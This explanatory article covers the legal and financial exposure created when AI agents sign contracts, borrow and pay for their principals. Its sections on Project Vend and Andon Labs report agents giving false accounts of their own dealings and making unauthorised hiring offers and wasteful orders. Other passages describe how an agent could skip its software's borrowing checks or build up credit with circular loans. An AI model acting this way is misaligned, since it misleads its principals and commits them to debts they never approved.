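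UETA's official commentary explains that the intention a contract requires comes from how people program and use the machine. For example, if a company's computer orders goods when stock runs low, the order counts as the company's act. UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer their agreement from their behaviour.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce (GovInfo), so it applies to most online business in New York too. Its provision on electronic agents (Justia) bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The provision doesn't explain when an action is attributable, so that depends on other law.

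The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in July 2024, covers actions taken by automated systems. Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. This holds even if the result was unexpected. Article 8, which countries can leave out, protects a principal from an action it could not reasonably have expected, but only if the other side knew or should have known that the principal did not expect it.

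A model law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's September 2026 status table (2026) doesn't list this one, which suggests no country had reported enacting it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a template that should make it easier for Commonwealth countries to adopt UNCITRAL's recent texts.

| Text | Where it has force | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UETA, section 14 | Every US state except New York | Whether the agent's particular act binds the principal |
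| E-SIGN | The whole US, for interstate and foreign commerce | When an act is attributable to the principal |
| UNCITRAL's model law | Apparently nowhere yet | The legal consequences of attribution, unless a country adopts article 8 |

Businesses can also settle these questions in their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

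### A $1,000 limit and a $20,000 order

Suppose the company tells its agent to spend at most $1,000 on sensors, and the agent orders 100 of them at $200 each. The supplier doesn't know about the limit and expects $20,000.

If a human employee had placed the order, a US court would ask whether the employee had authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency*, which US courts often follow, describes several ways in which a principal can become bound:

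- **Actual authority** exists if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has told or shown it, that the principal wants it to act in that way.
- **Apparent authority** exists if the other side reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did.
- **Ratification** happens if the principal approves an unauthorised act afterwards, either in words or through its conduct.

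The agent had no actual authority to spend $20,000, but a private limit generally doesn't defeat apparent authority. If a purchasing manager has ordered from the same supplier for years, the supplier can normally collect payment from the company even if the manager's boss had forbidden the latest order without telling the supplier.

If courts treat an AI agent in the same way, the result will depend on what the supplier saw.

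| What the supplier knew | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The company had told it about the $1,000 limit | The company doesn't owe $20,000 |
| The company had paid for similar orders from this agent | The company owes $20,000 |
| The order was the agent's first, but came through the company's official purchasing account | The company probably owes $20,000 |
| The agent had never ordered more than $500 of goods at a time | Uncertain, because a court might expect the supplier to ask |
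| Only the agent's own word connected it to the company | The company probably owes nothing |

The supplier can argue that the company chose the agent, gave it access to a purchasing account and could have blocked large orders. The supplier could not read the agent's instructions. If a company's private limits on its agent bound sellers, they would have to phone a human before accepting any order, which would remove most of the benefit of automated buying.

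The company can reply that it never told the supplier that the agent could spend $20,000. A supplier that receives an order 40 times larger than usual can prevent the loss by sending one email to confirm the order. This argument is stronger when the order is obviously strange. If the company could plausibly want 100 sensors, the supplier has no reason to ask.

Even a company with a good defence can lose it through ratification. If its staff discover the order, unpack the sensors and start using them, the company will probably have to pay. To avoid this, it should reject the order as soon as it finds out. Ratification normally requires the principal to know the important facts, so the outcome is less clear if a second piece of software pays the invoice automatically before anyone notices.

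### Whether software can be an agent in law

The *Restatement* describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", not as agents, because only a person can be an agent in the legal sense. A program therefore can't have apparent authority, though this may not help the company that uses it.

Treating the software as only a tool could easily make the company's position worse. The order would then be the company's own act, just as if an employee had typed the wrong number into a form, and the company could not argue that an agent had lacked authority. A court would ask whether a reasonable supplier would have understood the message as an order from the company. The company's private spending limit would matter only if it supported a defence such as mistake.

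The law firm Gilbert + Tobin questions whether the tool theory still works when an AI sets the terms using its own judgement. It quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that a principal's vague instructions can't show enough intention to support a contractual promise. For example, an instruction to "get whatever the project needs" doesn't specify sensors, prices or quantities.

Scholz's argument fits some extreme cases, but as a general rule it would reward principals for giving careless instructions. A company could keep the contracts it liked and reject the others by pointing out how little it had told its agent. UNCITRAL's guide avoids this by attributing an action to the user even if the user didn't know about the individual steps. It also states that the model law doesn't displace agency law, so a court could apply both.

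A human agent who wrongly claims to have authority may have to compensate the seller personally, but an AI agent can't because it has no legal personality. If the company isn't bound by the contract, the seller therefore bears the whole loss.

### The defence of mistake

A company that can't deny the order might argue that it was a mistake. US law sometimes lets a party cancel a contract over a serious mistake that only it made, particularly if the other side had reason to know of it. The supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake in an order for 100 sensors at the normal price of $200. The argument is therefore more useful when the price is absurd than when the quantity is excessive but the price is fair.

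Under UETA, someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering through a company's software can cancel the order if the software offered no chance to correct the error, provided that they act promptly, return any goods and have not benefited from them. This right covers only human errors, so a company whose own agent orders 1,000 sensors by mistake generally has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

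The best-known case on mistakes in trades made by programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using its own software. In April 2017, a fault cut off the outside prices that Quoine's system relied on, and most of the orders on the exchange disappeared. The system then began closing some customers' leveraged positions by buying ether for them at the best available price. That price was 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate, because B2C2's programmer had set it as a fallback for when market data ran out.

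B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. The exchange, Quoine, reversed the trades the next day. The court ruled four to one that this broke Quoine's contract with B2C2, because the exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible.

Quoine had argued that the trades were void because of a mistake B2C2 must have known about. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended when he wrote the software. He had not expected the fallback price to apply only when somebody on the other side was mistaken. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and believed such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

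The majority's test suits software that always gives the same output for the same input, but it is harder to apply to a language model. The engineers who trained the model had no view about the price of sensors, and the company that used it may have written only a sentence of instructions. Lord Mance's approach would be easier to apply because it doesn't require anyone to work out what a programmer was thinking.

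In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. According to a page on the airline's website, the discount wasn't available after travel. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

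The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently misled a customer, not that the chatbot had formed a contract, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But Air Canada lost even though it had published the correct rule, and a company that states its $1,000 limit only in an agent's private instructions gives people less warning than Air Canada did. Neither ruling decided whether such a limit protects the company against a supplier who didn't know about it.

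### How trade credit works

Most suppliers don't demand payment from established business customers before they ship goods. A typical purchase works like this:

1. The buyer sends a purchase order, which states what it wants and at what price.
2. The supplier accepts by confirming the order or by shipping the goods, which forms the contract.
3. The supplier delivers, and the buyer has a reasonable time to inspect the goods and reject any that are defective.
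4. The supplier sends an invoice, usually payable in 30 or 60 days.
5. The buyer pays. If it is late, the supplier may charge interest.

The supplier is lending the buyer the price of the goods from delivery until payment. If delivery takes a month and the buyer then has 60 days to pay, a control that checks only payments may not detect the purchase until about 90 days after the agent made it.

Trade credit also lets debts build up from regular orders. A company that buys $10,000 of goods a month on 60-day terms will owe about $20,000 at any time, even if it pays every invoice when due.

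US contracts often set interest on late payments at around 1.5% a month, which would add $300 a month to an unpaid $20,000 invoice. In the UK, a business that has not agreed another rate can charge 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. If the base rate were 4%, a £20,000 invoice paid a year late would cost an extra £2,400. EU law sets a similar minimum above the European Central Bank's rate.

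Some suppliers also offer a discount for early payment, such as 2% off for paying within 10 days instead of 30. An agent that tries to preserve its cash balance will turn this down. On a $100 invoice, it then pays $100 instead of $98 in return for 20 more days, which is equivalent to borrowing at about 37% a year (2/98 × 365/20). A rule that counts only cash outflow rewards the agent for this expensive choice.

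### Several reasonable limits

Suppliers usually set a credit limit for each customer, but no supplier's limit reflects what the agent is ordering elsewhere. Suppose five suppliers offer the company limits of between $2,000 and $6,000, which would be modest for a business with $500,000 of annual sales. The agent, which has a total budget of $1,000, orders from all five on the same day.

| Supplier | Credit limit | Agent's order | Payment due after |
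|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | $5,000 | $4,900 | 60 days |
| Packaging | $3,000 | $2,800 | 30 days |
| Printing | $2,000 | $1,900 | 30 days |
| Furniture | $4,000 | $3,800 | 60 days |
| Freight | $6,000 | $5,600 | 30 days |
| **Total** | **$20,000** | **$19,000** | |

Every supplier has stayed within its own limit, but the company owes $19,000. It pays nothing for the first 29 days, then has to pay $10,300 on day 30 and $8,700 on day 60.

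Suppliers can buy credit reports that show how promptly a company pays others. These help identify a customer already in trouble, but they may not show orders placed with other suppliers that morning. A buyer can also reuse its credit limit as it pays, so a $5,000 limit on 30-day terms allows about $60,000 of purchases in a year.

### Terms that cost more than the price

The price on an order can be a poor guide to what the company might owe. The table shows some terms an agent could accept along with the price.

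| What the agent agrees to | Cash at the start | What the principal could owe |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at least 500 parts a month at $4 each for two years | $0 | $48,000 |
| Compensate the other side for claims by third parties (an indemnity), with no maximum | $0 | No limit |
| Deliver 1,000 parts at $10 each | Receives $10,000 | $15,000 on top of a refund, if replacements cost the buyer $25 each |
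| Rent a shop for three years at $7,500 a month | $7,500 | $270,000 |
| Employ two full-time workers at $25 an hour | $0 until payday | $104,000 a year |

Like the uncovered call option, the delivery promise can cost more as the market price rises. If the company can't deliver, the buyer can purchase the parts elsewhere and claim the difference. If replacements cost $25 each, the claim is $15 on each of 1,000 parts, or $15,000.

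Contracts often cap each side's liability, for example at the fees paid over 12 months, but many exclude indemnities from the cap. An agent that checks only whether a contract contains a cap could miss the exclusion. On a $50-a-month data subscription, a 12-month cap would be $600, but a claim under the excluded indemnity could reach any amount.

Breaking a contract can cost less than performing it. If the company cancels the $20,000 sensor order before delivery and the supplier resells the sensors for $17,000, the company would owe roughly $3,000 plus the supplier's costs. If the supplier had made the sensors specially and nobody else wanted them, the company might owe the full $20,000.

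Many US states, including California, similarly reduce a landlord's claim by the rent it could reasonably get from someone else. Suppose the company leaves the shop after one year, and the landlord takes four months to find a tenant who pays $6,500 a month. The company would owe $30,000 for the empty months and a $1,000 shortfall for each of the remaining 20, a total of $50,000 instead of $180,000. The saving depends on the local rental market, so a principal setting a firm limit should still count the full rent.

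Wages are more like a cloud bill. US employers can usually dismiss workers without paying for the rest of the year, but they must pay for every hour already worked. Local laws and the employment contract can add notice pay, taxes and other costs.

### Project Vend

The AI company Anthropic tested how an agent behaves when it can make business promises in *Project Vend* (2025). A version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

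Claudius had little power to put anyone in debt to an outside supplier. Its email tool didn't send real emails. Staff at Andon Labs, the company that helped run the trial, did the physical work and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler, so if it promised too much, the promise went to people running the experiment.

Claudius also gave unreliable accounts of its own contracts. It once claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional home address, to sign its contract with Andon Labs. A principal should not rely solely on an agent's account of what it has agreed to.

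In *Project Vend: Phase two*, also from 2025, Anthropic gave Claudius better tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. An employee asked whether the shop would agree to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both AIs supported the deal until another employee pointed out the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law.

The deal would have been a forward purchase, which creates the whole obligation immediately but postpones payment. If the shop had agreed to buy 10,000 pounds of onions at 50 cents a pound, it would have owed $5,000 in January. If the price had fallen to 30 cents by then, the onions would have been worth $3,000. An office shop with nowhere to store five tons of onions would probably have recovered much less.

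The 1958 law bans onion futures on exchanges, so a private contract for actual delivery might have been legal. If it was, the employee's objection stopped the deal for the wrong reason. A spending limit might not have caught the deal, since no money was due until January.

Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no permission to hire anyone. An AI supervisor, Seymour Cash, was only a partial solution. It approved Claudius's requests to give customers lenient financial treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

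### Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs took on larger commitments in 2026 with Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The shop has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total. If the rent came out of Luna's budget, rent alone would use up the money in just over 13 months.

The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed the lease instead of Luna, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* quotes Petersson confirming that they "did have to" sign it. If they signed on behalf of Andon Labs, the company owes the rent. The founders would owe it themselves only if they signed personally or guaranteed the rent.

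Andon Labs is also responsible for the shop's employment contracts. Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and chose two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, as Fortune (2026) reports. If the shop fails, the workers can claim their wages from Andon Labs, which has assets.

Humans are less involved in buying stock. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and deals to sell artists' work, and that "no human approved those decisions first". It could use the shop's bank account and purchasing tools, and it turned to a group of people it called the Board with problems it couldn't solve. However, Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases. Both accounts can be true if only larger orders need approval.

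An AI's description of its own independence is weak evidence. Luna told an interviewer why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, then admitted minutes later that the shop didn't sell tea. It also wrote that it could technically dismiss employees. In August, Luna did recommend a dismissal, but only after Andon Labs had prompted it to look up its own attendance policy, and people reviewed and carried out the recommendation (The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes the conversation logs).

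Andon Labs would be legally responsible if the shop failed, although Luna wrote that it would be "my failure" and not that of a team of engineers working out of sight.

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna placed large unnecessary orders in the first two weeks. Andon Labs gave another agent, Mona, a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Mona has also sent suppliers emails marked "EMERGENCY" to try to cancel mistaken orders. Whether a cancellation avoids the debt depends on the supplier's goodwill and how far the order has progressed.

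Andon Labs signed the café's lease, according to *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, while the AI agent, Mona, set up the electricity and internet contracts, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. These contracts are smaller than a lease, but the electricity bill grows with use and an internet contract may have a minimum term.

These trials were small, and Andon Labs, which ran them, wanted to learn from the mistakes, so the results can't show how often agents make bad contracts. The company kept people involved in the lease and employment but let its agents take on many smaller debts.

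### Whether credit checks and signatures are enough

Long before AI, businesses had to deal with employees who exceeded their authority and customers who couldn't pay. Suppliers often require a new customer to complete a credit application, and may require an officer of the company to sign it. Landlords commonly ask for financial accounts, a deposit and sometimes a personal guarantee. These checks make it unlikely that an unknown agent could rent a shop or get $20,000 of goods on credit from a cautious supplier on its first day.

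The law provides some of the protection. California requires a signed written agreement for a lease longer than one year, and anyone who signs it for somebody else needs written authority. Online identity checks can have the same effect. Willison quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona could handle one permit because the service didn't require BankID, a Swedish electronic ID that belongs to a particular person. A person has to take part when a service requires BankID.

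Signature rules give a company less protection on ordinary purchases. Most US states require some signed record for a sale of goods worth $500 or more, but an email or a click can count as a signature. Between businesses, a buyer can also lose the right to use a missing signature as a defence if the supplier sends a written confirmation, the buyer has reason to know what it contains, and the buyer doesn't object in writing within 10 days. A company could lose the defence this way while the confirmation sits unread in its agent's inbox, though the supplier would still have to prove that the two sides made a contract.

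Credit checks have a different weakness, because they measure what the company can afford and not what it meant the agent to spend. A supplier might reasonably lend $20,000 to a business with $500,000 of annual sales, even though the agent's budget was $1,000, because the business would be able to pay. A company with better credit can therefore lose more before any supplier becomes worried.

The company could tell its suppliers about the limit in writing. A supplier that knows the agent isn't authorized to spend more than $1,000 will struggle to argue that it reasonably believed otherwise. But if the company tells each of the five suppliers that the limit is $1,000, the agent can still order $5,000 of goods without any of them noticing. To keep the total to $1,000 this way, the company would have to give each supplier a limit of $200.

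## Loans and credit lines for agents

A loan can defeat the simplest budget, a rule that the agent may spend whatever is in its wallet. If a company puts $1,000 in the wallet and the agent borrows another $5,000, the wallet holds $6,000 and the rule lets the agent spend all of it.

A limit on total payments works better, because borrowing doesn't raise it. But if the limit counts repayments as spending, an agent that has reached it can't pay back the loan, and the interest keeps growing.

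Agents can borrow in three ways:

- **On the principal's credit:** the agent draws on a card or credit line that a lender has already granted to its principal.
- **Against collateral:** the agent or its principal deposits assets, which the lender can sell if the debt grows too large.
- **On the agent's own record:** the lender takes no security and relies on how the agent has behaved so far.

Business credit can give agents access to large sums. *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Mercury, a bank-account provider, launched cards for agents in August 2026. Software can also draw directly on some business credit lines. Circle, a digital-currency company, requires a business to agree its credit line offline, but a program with the right key can then request money. Circle's sample account has used $250,000 of its $1 million limit, so an agent with the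 key to such an account might be able to borrow another $750,000.

If the agent wastes its own $1,000 and the borrowed $5,000, the company loses $6,000 under either of the first two arrangements, because the lender collects the $5,000 from the company's other assets or from the collateral. Under the third, the company loses only $1,000, unless it guaranteed the loan or is legally the borrower.

### How a loan on Aave works

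Aave is a lending service that runs on blockchains through smart contracts, programs that hold assets and apply rules automatically. It doesn't check a borrower's income or ask what the loan is for. A loan goes through these steps:

1. The borrower deposits cryptocurrency as collateral.
2. Aave lets the borrower take out a fraction of the collateral's value, called the loan-to-value ratio. At 75%, the example in Aave's *Glossary*, $10,000 of ether supports a loan of up to $7,500.
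3. Interest accumulates at a variable rate.
4. If the debt becomes too large relative to the collateral, anyone can repay some of it and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus. This is liquidation.

Aave's *Health Factor* gives the formula that determines when liquidation can start:

**Health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold ÷ debt**

With $10,000 of ether, a threshold of 80% and a $6,000 debt, the health factor is 1.33. Liquidation becomes possible when it drops below 1, which happens if the ether loses more than 25% of its value. At 10% annual interest, the debt would reach $6,600 after a year, and a fall of just over 17.5% would then make liquidation possible.

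If the ether's value falls 27%, to $7,300, the health factor drops to 0.97 and a liquidator can repay up to half the debt. With a 5% bonus, a liquidator who repays $3,000 takes $3,150 of ether. The borrower then has $4,150 of collateral against a $3,000 debt, which raises the health factor to 1.11.

The half-debt limit doesn't protect small borrowers. If the collateral or the debt is worth less than $2,000, a liquidator can repay the whole debt at once. The same applies to any loan with a health factor of 0.95 or less.

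In a severe crash, the collateral can become worth less than the debt. The programming school RareSkills gives the example of an $800 loan backed by assets that have dropped to $700. The borrower has no reason to repay, and the $100 shortfall is bad debt. Morpho, another crypto lending service, counts bad debt as a loss for its lenders. The borrower loses the collateral, but in practice nobody tries to collect the rest.

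Some collateralised loans don't enlarge an agent's budget. In an example from Floe's *Agent Operators*, an agent deposits $10,000 of USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and borrows $9,500 of the same currency. The agent then has $500 less to spend, and a price change can't cause liquidation because the collateral and the debt are both in USDC.

### Borrowing against what the last loan bought

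An agent can also use a loan to buy more ether, deposit that ether and borrow again. With a first deposit D and a loan-to-value ratio v, the first loan is vD, the second is v²D and the third is v³D. The total collateral approaches:

**D + vD + v²D + v³D + … = D/(1 − v)**

At 75%, the limit is four times the first deposit. The table starts with $1,000 of ether and assumes a liquidation threshold of 80%, no fees and no interest.

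| Loans taken | Total ether | Debt | Fall that starts liquidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,750 | $750 | 46.4% |
| 2 | $2,313 | $1,313 | 29.1% |
| 3 | $2,734 | $1,734 | 20.7% |
| 5 | $3,288 | $2,288 | 13.0% |
| 10 | $3,831 | $2,831 | 7.6% |
| Limit | $4,000 | $3,000 | 6.3% |

An agent that had borrowed up to the limit would lose its original $1,000 if ether fell 25%, whereas one that had never borrowed would lose $250. If the lenders absorb any bad debt, the borrowing agent can lose no more than that $1,000. With a lender that can pursue the principal, a 50% fall would wipe out the $1,000 and leave the principal owing another $1,000.

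A control that tracks net cash flow would miss this, because each loan brings in exactly as much as the next purchase costs. A $1,000 cap on total purchases would block the second purchase, since the first two cost $1,313 together.

The agent may not need to make separate purchases, however, because Aave now offers a connection for AI agents that can prepare the borrowing, the exchange and the new deposit as a single order. The user chooses a leverage multiple, such as 2, and sees the resulting health factor before signing. Aave emphasises that nothing happens until the wallet approves, but it also supports a MetaMask wallet for agents, whose settings determine whether a person sees the order before the wallet signs it.

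### Lending an agent your borrowing power

Credit delegation lets an agent borrow against its principal's collateral without holding that collateral. Aave's *Credit Delegation* explains that the principal approves a borrowing limit for each currency, and that Aave refuses any loan that would immediately expose the principal to liquidation. The agent receives the money, and the debt appears on the principal's account.

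Interest can raise that debt above the approved amount. Aave's contract code, published on the blockchain explorer Etherscan, reduces the agent's allowance when the agent borrows, but later adds interest to the debt without checking the allowance again. If the owner approves 500 USDC and the agent borrows all of it at 10% a year, the owner owes 550 USDC after one year and 605 after two. Cancelling the approval prevents new loans but doesn't stop the interest.

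Repaying a loan doesn't restore the allowance. An agent that borrows 500 USDC and pays it back has to wait for a new approval, so this limit is stricter than a supplier's credit limit.

Raising the limit is easy to get wrong because, in the code of Aave's *DebtTokenBase*, a new approval replaces whatever is left of the old one. Suppose the agent has borrowed its full 500 USDC and the owner wants to raise the total to 700. The owner would need to enter 200, because entering 700 would let the agent borrow another 700, for a total of 1,200.

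The approval also limits the debt in units of a currency, not in dollars. If the agent borrows half an ether when ether trades at $3,000 and sells it, it has in effect sold ether short, with the owner's savings as security. The owner owes $1,500 at first, and $3,000 if the price doubles.

### Agent Credit, ClawCredit and Bank of Bots

Three products from 2026 offer credit specifically to agents. The table summarises their own documents and launch announcements.

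| Product | Who owes the money | Who sets the limit | What happens on default | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Credit | The collateral's owner | The owner | Liquidators can take the collateral | No loan figures |
| ClawCredit | Unclear, but a human repays | The lender's risk software | The lender suspends credit and lowers the agent's score | No loan figures |
| Bank of Bots | Unclear | Unclear for loans | Not stated | One announced loan of undisclosed size |

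Agent Credit is free software that lets an agent use credit delegation on Aave. It appeared on February 9, 2026, and its launch page had about 100 followers, according to Product Hunt's *Agent Credit* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many people have borrowed with it. The developer, aaronjmars, says in *Agent Credit* that the owner owes the debt, and recommends approving only $50 to $100 at first.

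The software adds a cap on each loan and refuses any loan that would take the owner's health factor below 1.5. With $10,000 of collateral and an 80% threshold, that floor allows $5,333 of debt. But the agent runs the scripts that contain these two checks and has its own key, so it could presumably skip them by contacting Aave directly. Only the approved amount and Aave's looser check would then limit its borrowing.

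t54 Labs' ClawCredit pays for online services on an agent's behalf and collects later. According to the company's *ClawCredit SDK for Open Claw*, ClawCredit sets credit limits based on the agent's repayment history, how fully the agent has integrated the product and how much data it supplies, and can update them daily. One version of the instructions, in ClawHub's *Claw Credit by t54*, asks for the agent's main code. In a later version, which Rizaldiii uploaded as *T54*, the agent submits data about its behaviour every six hours until it qualifies.

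The later instructions tell the agent to get its user's consent to the privacy policy, but they don't require consent to each purchase on credit. The user has to repay through a website. If a payment is late, the agent's credit stops and its score falls by 15 to 100 points. The instructions don't state whether t54 would take the user to court.

In its May security review of *Claw Credit by t54* (2026), ClawHub warned that an agent could leave its user responsible for repayment, and found no spending caps or approval for individual purchases. Chandler Fang, t54's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the financial system must currently pass all liability back to a human. He considers this a problem, but it suggests that ClawCredit's users should expect to be liable for the debt. The sums may be small, since most examples in the instructions are for around $5.

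Bank of Bots claims to have made the world's first loan to an AI agent. The Paypers also covered the launch and attributed the claim to the company. In FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026), the company describes how the agent applied, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received the money without a human taking part at that moment. The agent's human operator had already passed an identity check, and the lender based its decision only "partially" on the agent's activity. The announcement doesn't give the loan's amount, interest rate or default terms.

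Software can't be the legal borrower, so either the operator owes the money or the lender may have nobody to sue. The signature on a loan agreement shows which software accepted the terms but doesn't determine who has to pay.

Bank of Bots also scores agents from 0 to 100, and a high score can raise a limit that the operator set for other spending. According to ClawHub's *Bank of Bots*, an agent scoring 80 or more gets 1.5 times its normal limits, and one scoring below 45 gets 0.6 times. If the operator has switched this feature on, a record of reliable payment can raise a $1,000 limit to $1,500, even if the operator still has only $1,000 to spare. The same instructions list dozens of commands but none for taking out a loan.

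### Whether lenders will keep the debt small

A lender that risks its own money has a good reason to limit what an agent can borrow. Clawloan offers unsecured loans of $10 to $50 to new agents, $100 to $500 to agents with five or more successful repayments, and $1,000 or more to trusted agents. If an agent defaults and the lender can't collect from the principal, the principal loses only whatever money of its own the agent has lost.

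There was little sign of such lending in early 2026. In *Why Agents Shouldn't Borrow Money*, an AI agent called George (2026) described trying to borrow from Clawloan in February and getting an error. George reported that Clawloan held $71 in deposits, had four registered agents and had issued no loans. An agent's account of its own dealings isn't very reliable, but these figures are specific. Clawloan may have grown since.

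A lender can be much less cautious about the agent when the principal guarantees the loan or provides collateral. A lender holding $10,000 of ether against a $6,000 debt can get its money back even if the agent wastes the whole loan, so it has to watch the price of ether but doesn't need to evaluate the agent's plan.

Even a lender without a guarantee cares about the total return on its loans, so it can accept some defaults. If it charges 10% interest per loan and has no other costs, it breaks even when about 9% of borrowers repay nothing. Its willingness to lend is therefore weak evidence that any particular loan is wise.

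As with the five suppliers, limits add up when lenders can't see each other's loans. An agent could also use loans from one lender to build its reputation with another. Suppose two lenders each start an agent at $50 and raise its limit to $500 after five repayments. The agent borrows $50 from the first, repays it with $50 from the second, then repays the second with a new loan from the first, and so on. It only needs to earn enough to cover the interest, and after five repayments to each lender it can borrow $1,000 in total instead of $100.

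Public blockchains don't fully solve this. Anyone can look up the loans on them, but an agent can use several wallets, and a bank loan or supplier's invoice won't appear there. A borrower's proofs of payment may also be incomplete. According to the documentation for a small credit project on GitHub, the borrower chooses which proofs to submit, so a lender can't tell what is missing. Lenders would need a shared record that links every wallet and loan to the principal behind it, including loans the agent doesn't disclose.

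## What limits on payments cover

Banks, card companies and crypto firms now sell several ways to limit what an agent pays. Nearly all are payment-time controls, which check a payment when money is about to move. They can limit cash outflow well, but how well they limit debt depends on what the agent buys.

| Control | What it checks | What it limits | Debts it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-payment cap | The size of each payment | The largest single payment | Later instalments, and the total of many small payments |
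| Daily or monthly cap | Payments so far in the period | Cash outflow in that period | Anything due in a later period |
| Approved payees | Who receives the money | Where the money can go | Everything the agent agrees to owe |
| Single-use virtual card | Whether anyone has used the card number before | One purchase | The rest of any contract that the purchase starts |
| Prepaid wallet | Whether the balance covers the payment | Cash outflow until the next top-up | Any debt the seller can collect from the principal |
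| Human approval | Whatever the approval screen shows | Payments that a person rejects | Terms missing from the screen, and deals with nothing to pay yet |

A list of approved payees doesn't limit how much an agent can spend, so companies usually combine it with a budget. Dakota, whose payment software lets firms set budgets for agents, warns that each payee has a separate budget unless there is also an overall ceiling. Without a ceiling, an agent with four payees at $500 each can spend $2,000. Adding a fifth raises that to $2,500, although nobody has changed any payee's budget. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee.

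A balance check shows only whether a wallet holds enough money for a payment. Agent software from Fireblocks, which stores cryptocurrency for companies, can run such a check. Fireblocks writes that the check "is not a spending limit", because a funded wallet pays whatever the merchant quotes. An agent with $1,000 could pass the check and pay $900 for a web page that should cost one cent.

Fireblocks recommends a cap on each payment, an hourly or daily cap, a list of permitted recipients and human approval for large sums. It enforces these rules on its own systems, so they hold even if an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent. The wallet's balance also limits what the agent can spend, but only until somebody adds money. Fireblocks suggests topping wallets up on a schedule, and a wallet refilled to $1,000 every week could pay out $52,000 in a year.

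### How a card charge can grow after approval

A virtual card is a card number without a plastic card, usually with its own limit. Like any card payment, a purchase with one goes through several steps:

1. **Authorisation:** the merchant asks the card issuer to approve a sum, and the issuer checks it against the card's limits.
2. **Hold:** the issuer sets that sum aside, which reduces what the customer can still spend. No money moves yet.
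3. **Capture:** the merchant submits the final amount, sometimes days later, and the issuer adds it to the customer's bill.
4. **Adjustment:** a refund, an extra charge or a dispute changes the amount afterwards.

Spending limits mostly apply at the first step, but the merchant sets the final amount at the third. American restaurants often authorise the bill and add the tip later, so a $100 dinner becomes a $120 charge. A hotel can add minibar charges after the guest has left. Some fuel pumps authorise $1, then capture the full price of the petrol.

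A merchant can also submit a charge without first asking the issuer to authorise it. A shop or airline whose card terminal is offline may accept a card, store the details and submit the charge later, so the issuer cannot check the limit before the customer gets the goods. Card networks restrict which merchants can do this and for how much, and an issuer may be able to reject a charge that breaks the rules, but the agent will already have made the purchase.

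An ordinary credit limit has the same weakness. Citibank's card agreement defines an "Overlimit Amount" as the sum by which a balance exceeds the credit limit, so the limit evidently doesn't stop every charge. The agreement also requires cardholders to pay for their transactions even if they didn't present the card or sign for them.

Suppose an agent with a $1,000 monthly cap pays for ten $100 dinners for the company's clients. All ten charges pass the cap, but 20% tips bring the company's bill to $1,200. A principal can handle this modest overshoot by setting the cap a little low or blocking restaurants and hotels. Future instalments are a much bigger gap in what the cap covers.

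### Robinhood's credit card and the $1,000 monthly cap

In May 2026, Robinhood launched a credit card for agents alongside its trading accounts. The agent gets its own virtual card, linked to the customer's Robinhood Gold Card, and by default can't see the main card number. The customer sets a spending limit that the agent can't change, and can add a monthly limit or require approval for every purchase. The customer can also delete the card at any time. *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Robinhood has about 700,000 Gold customers and is the first big retail brand to offer such a card, though the payment firms Stripe and Ramp also sell virtual cards for agents.

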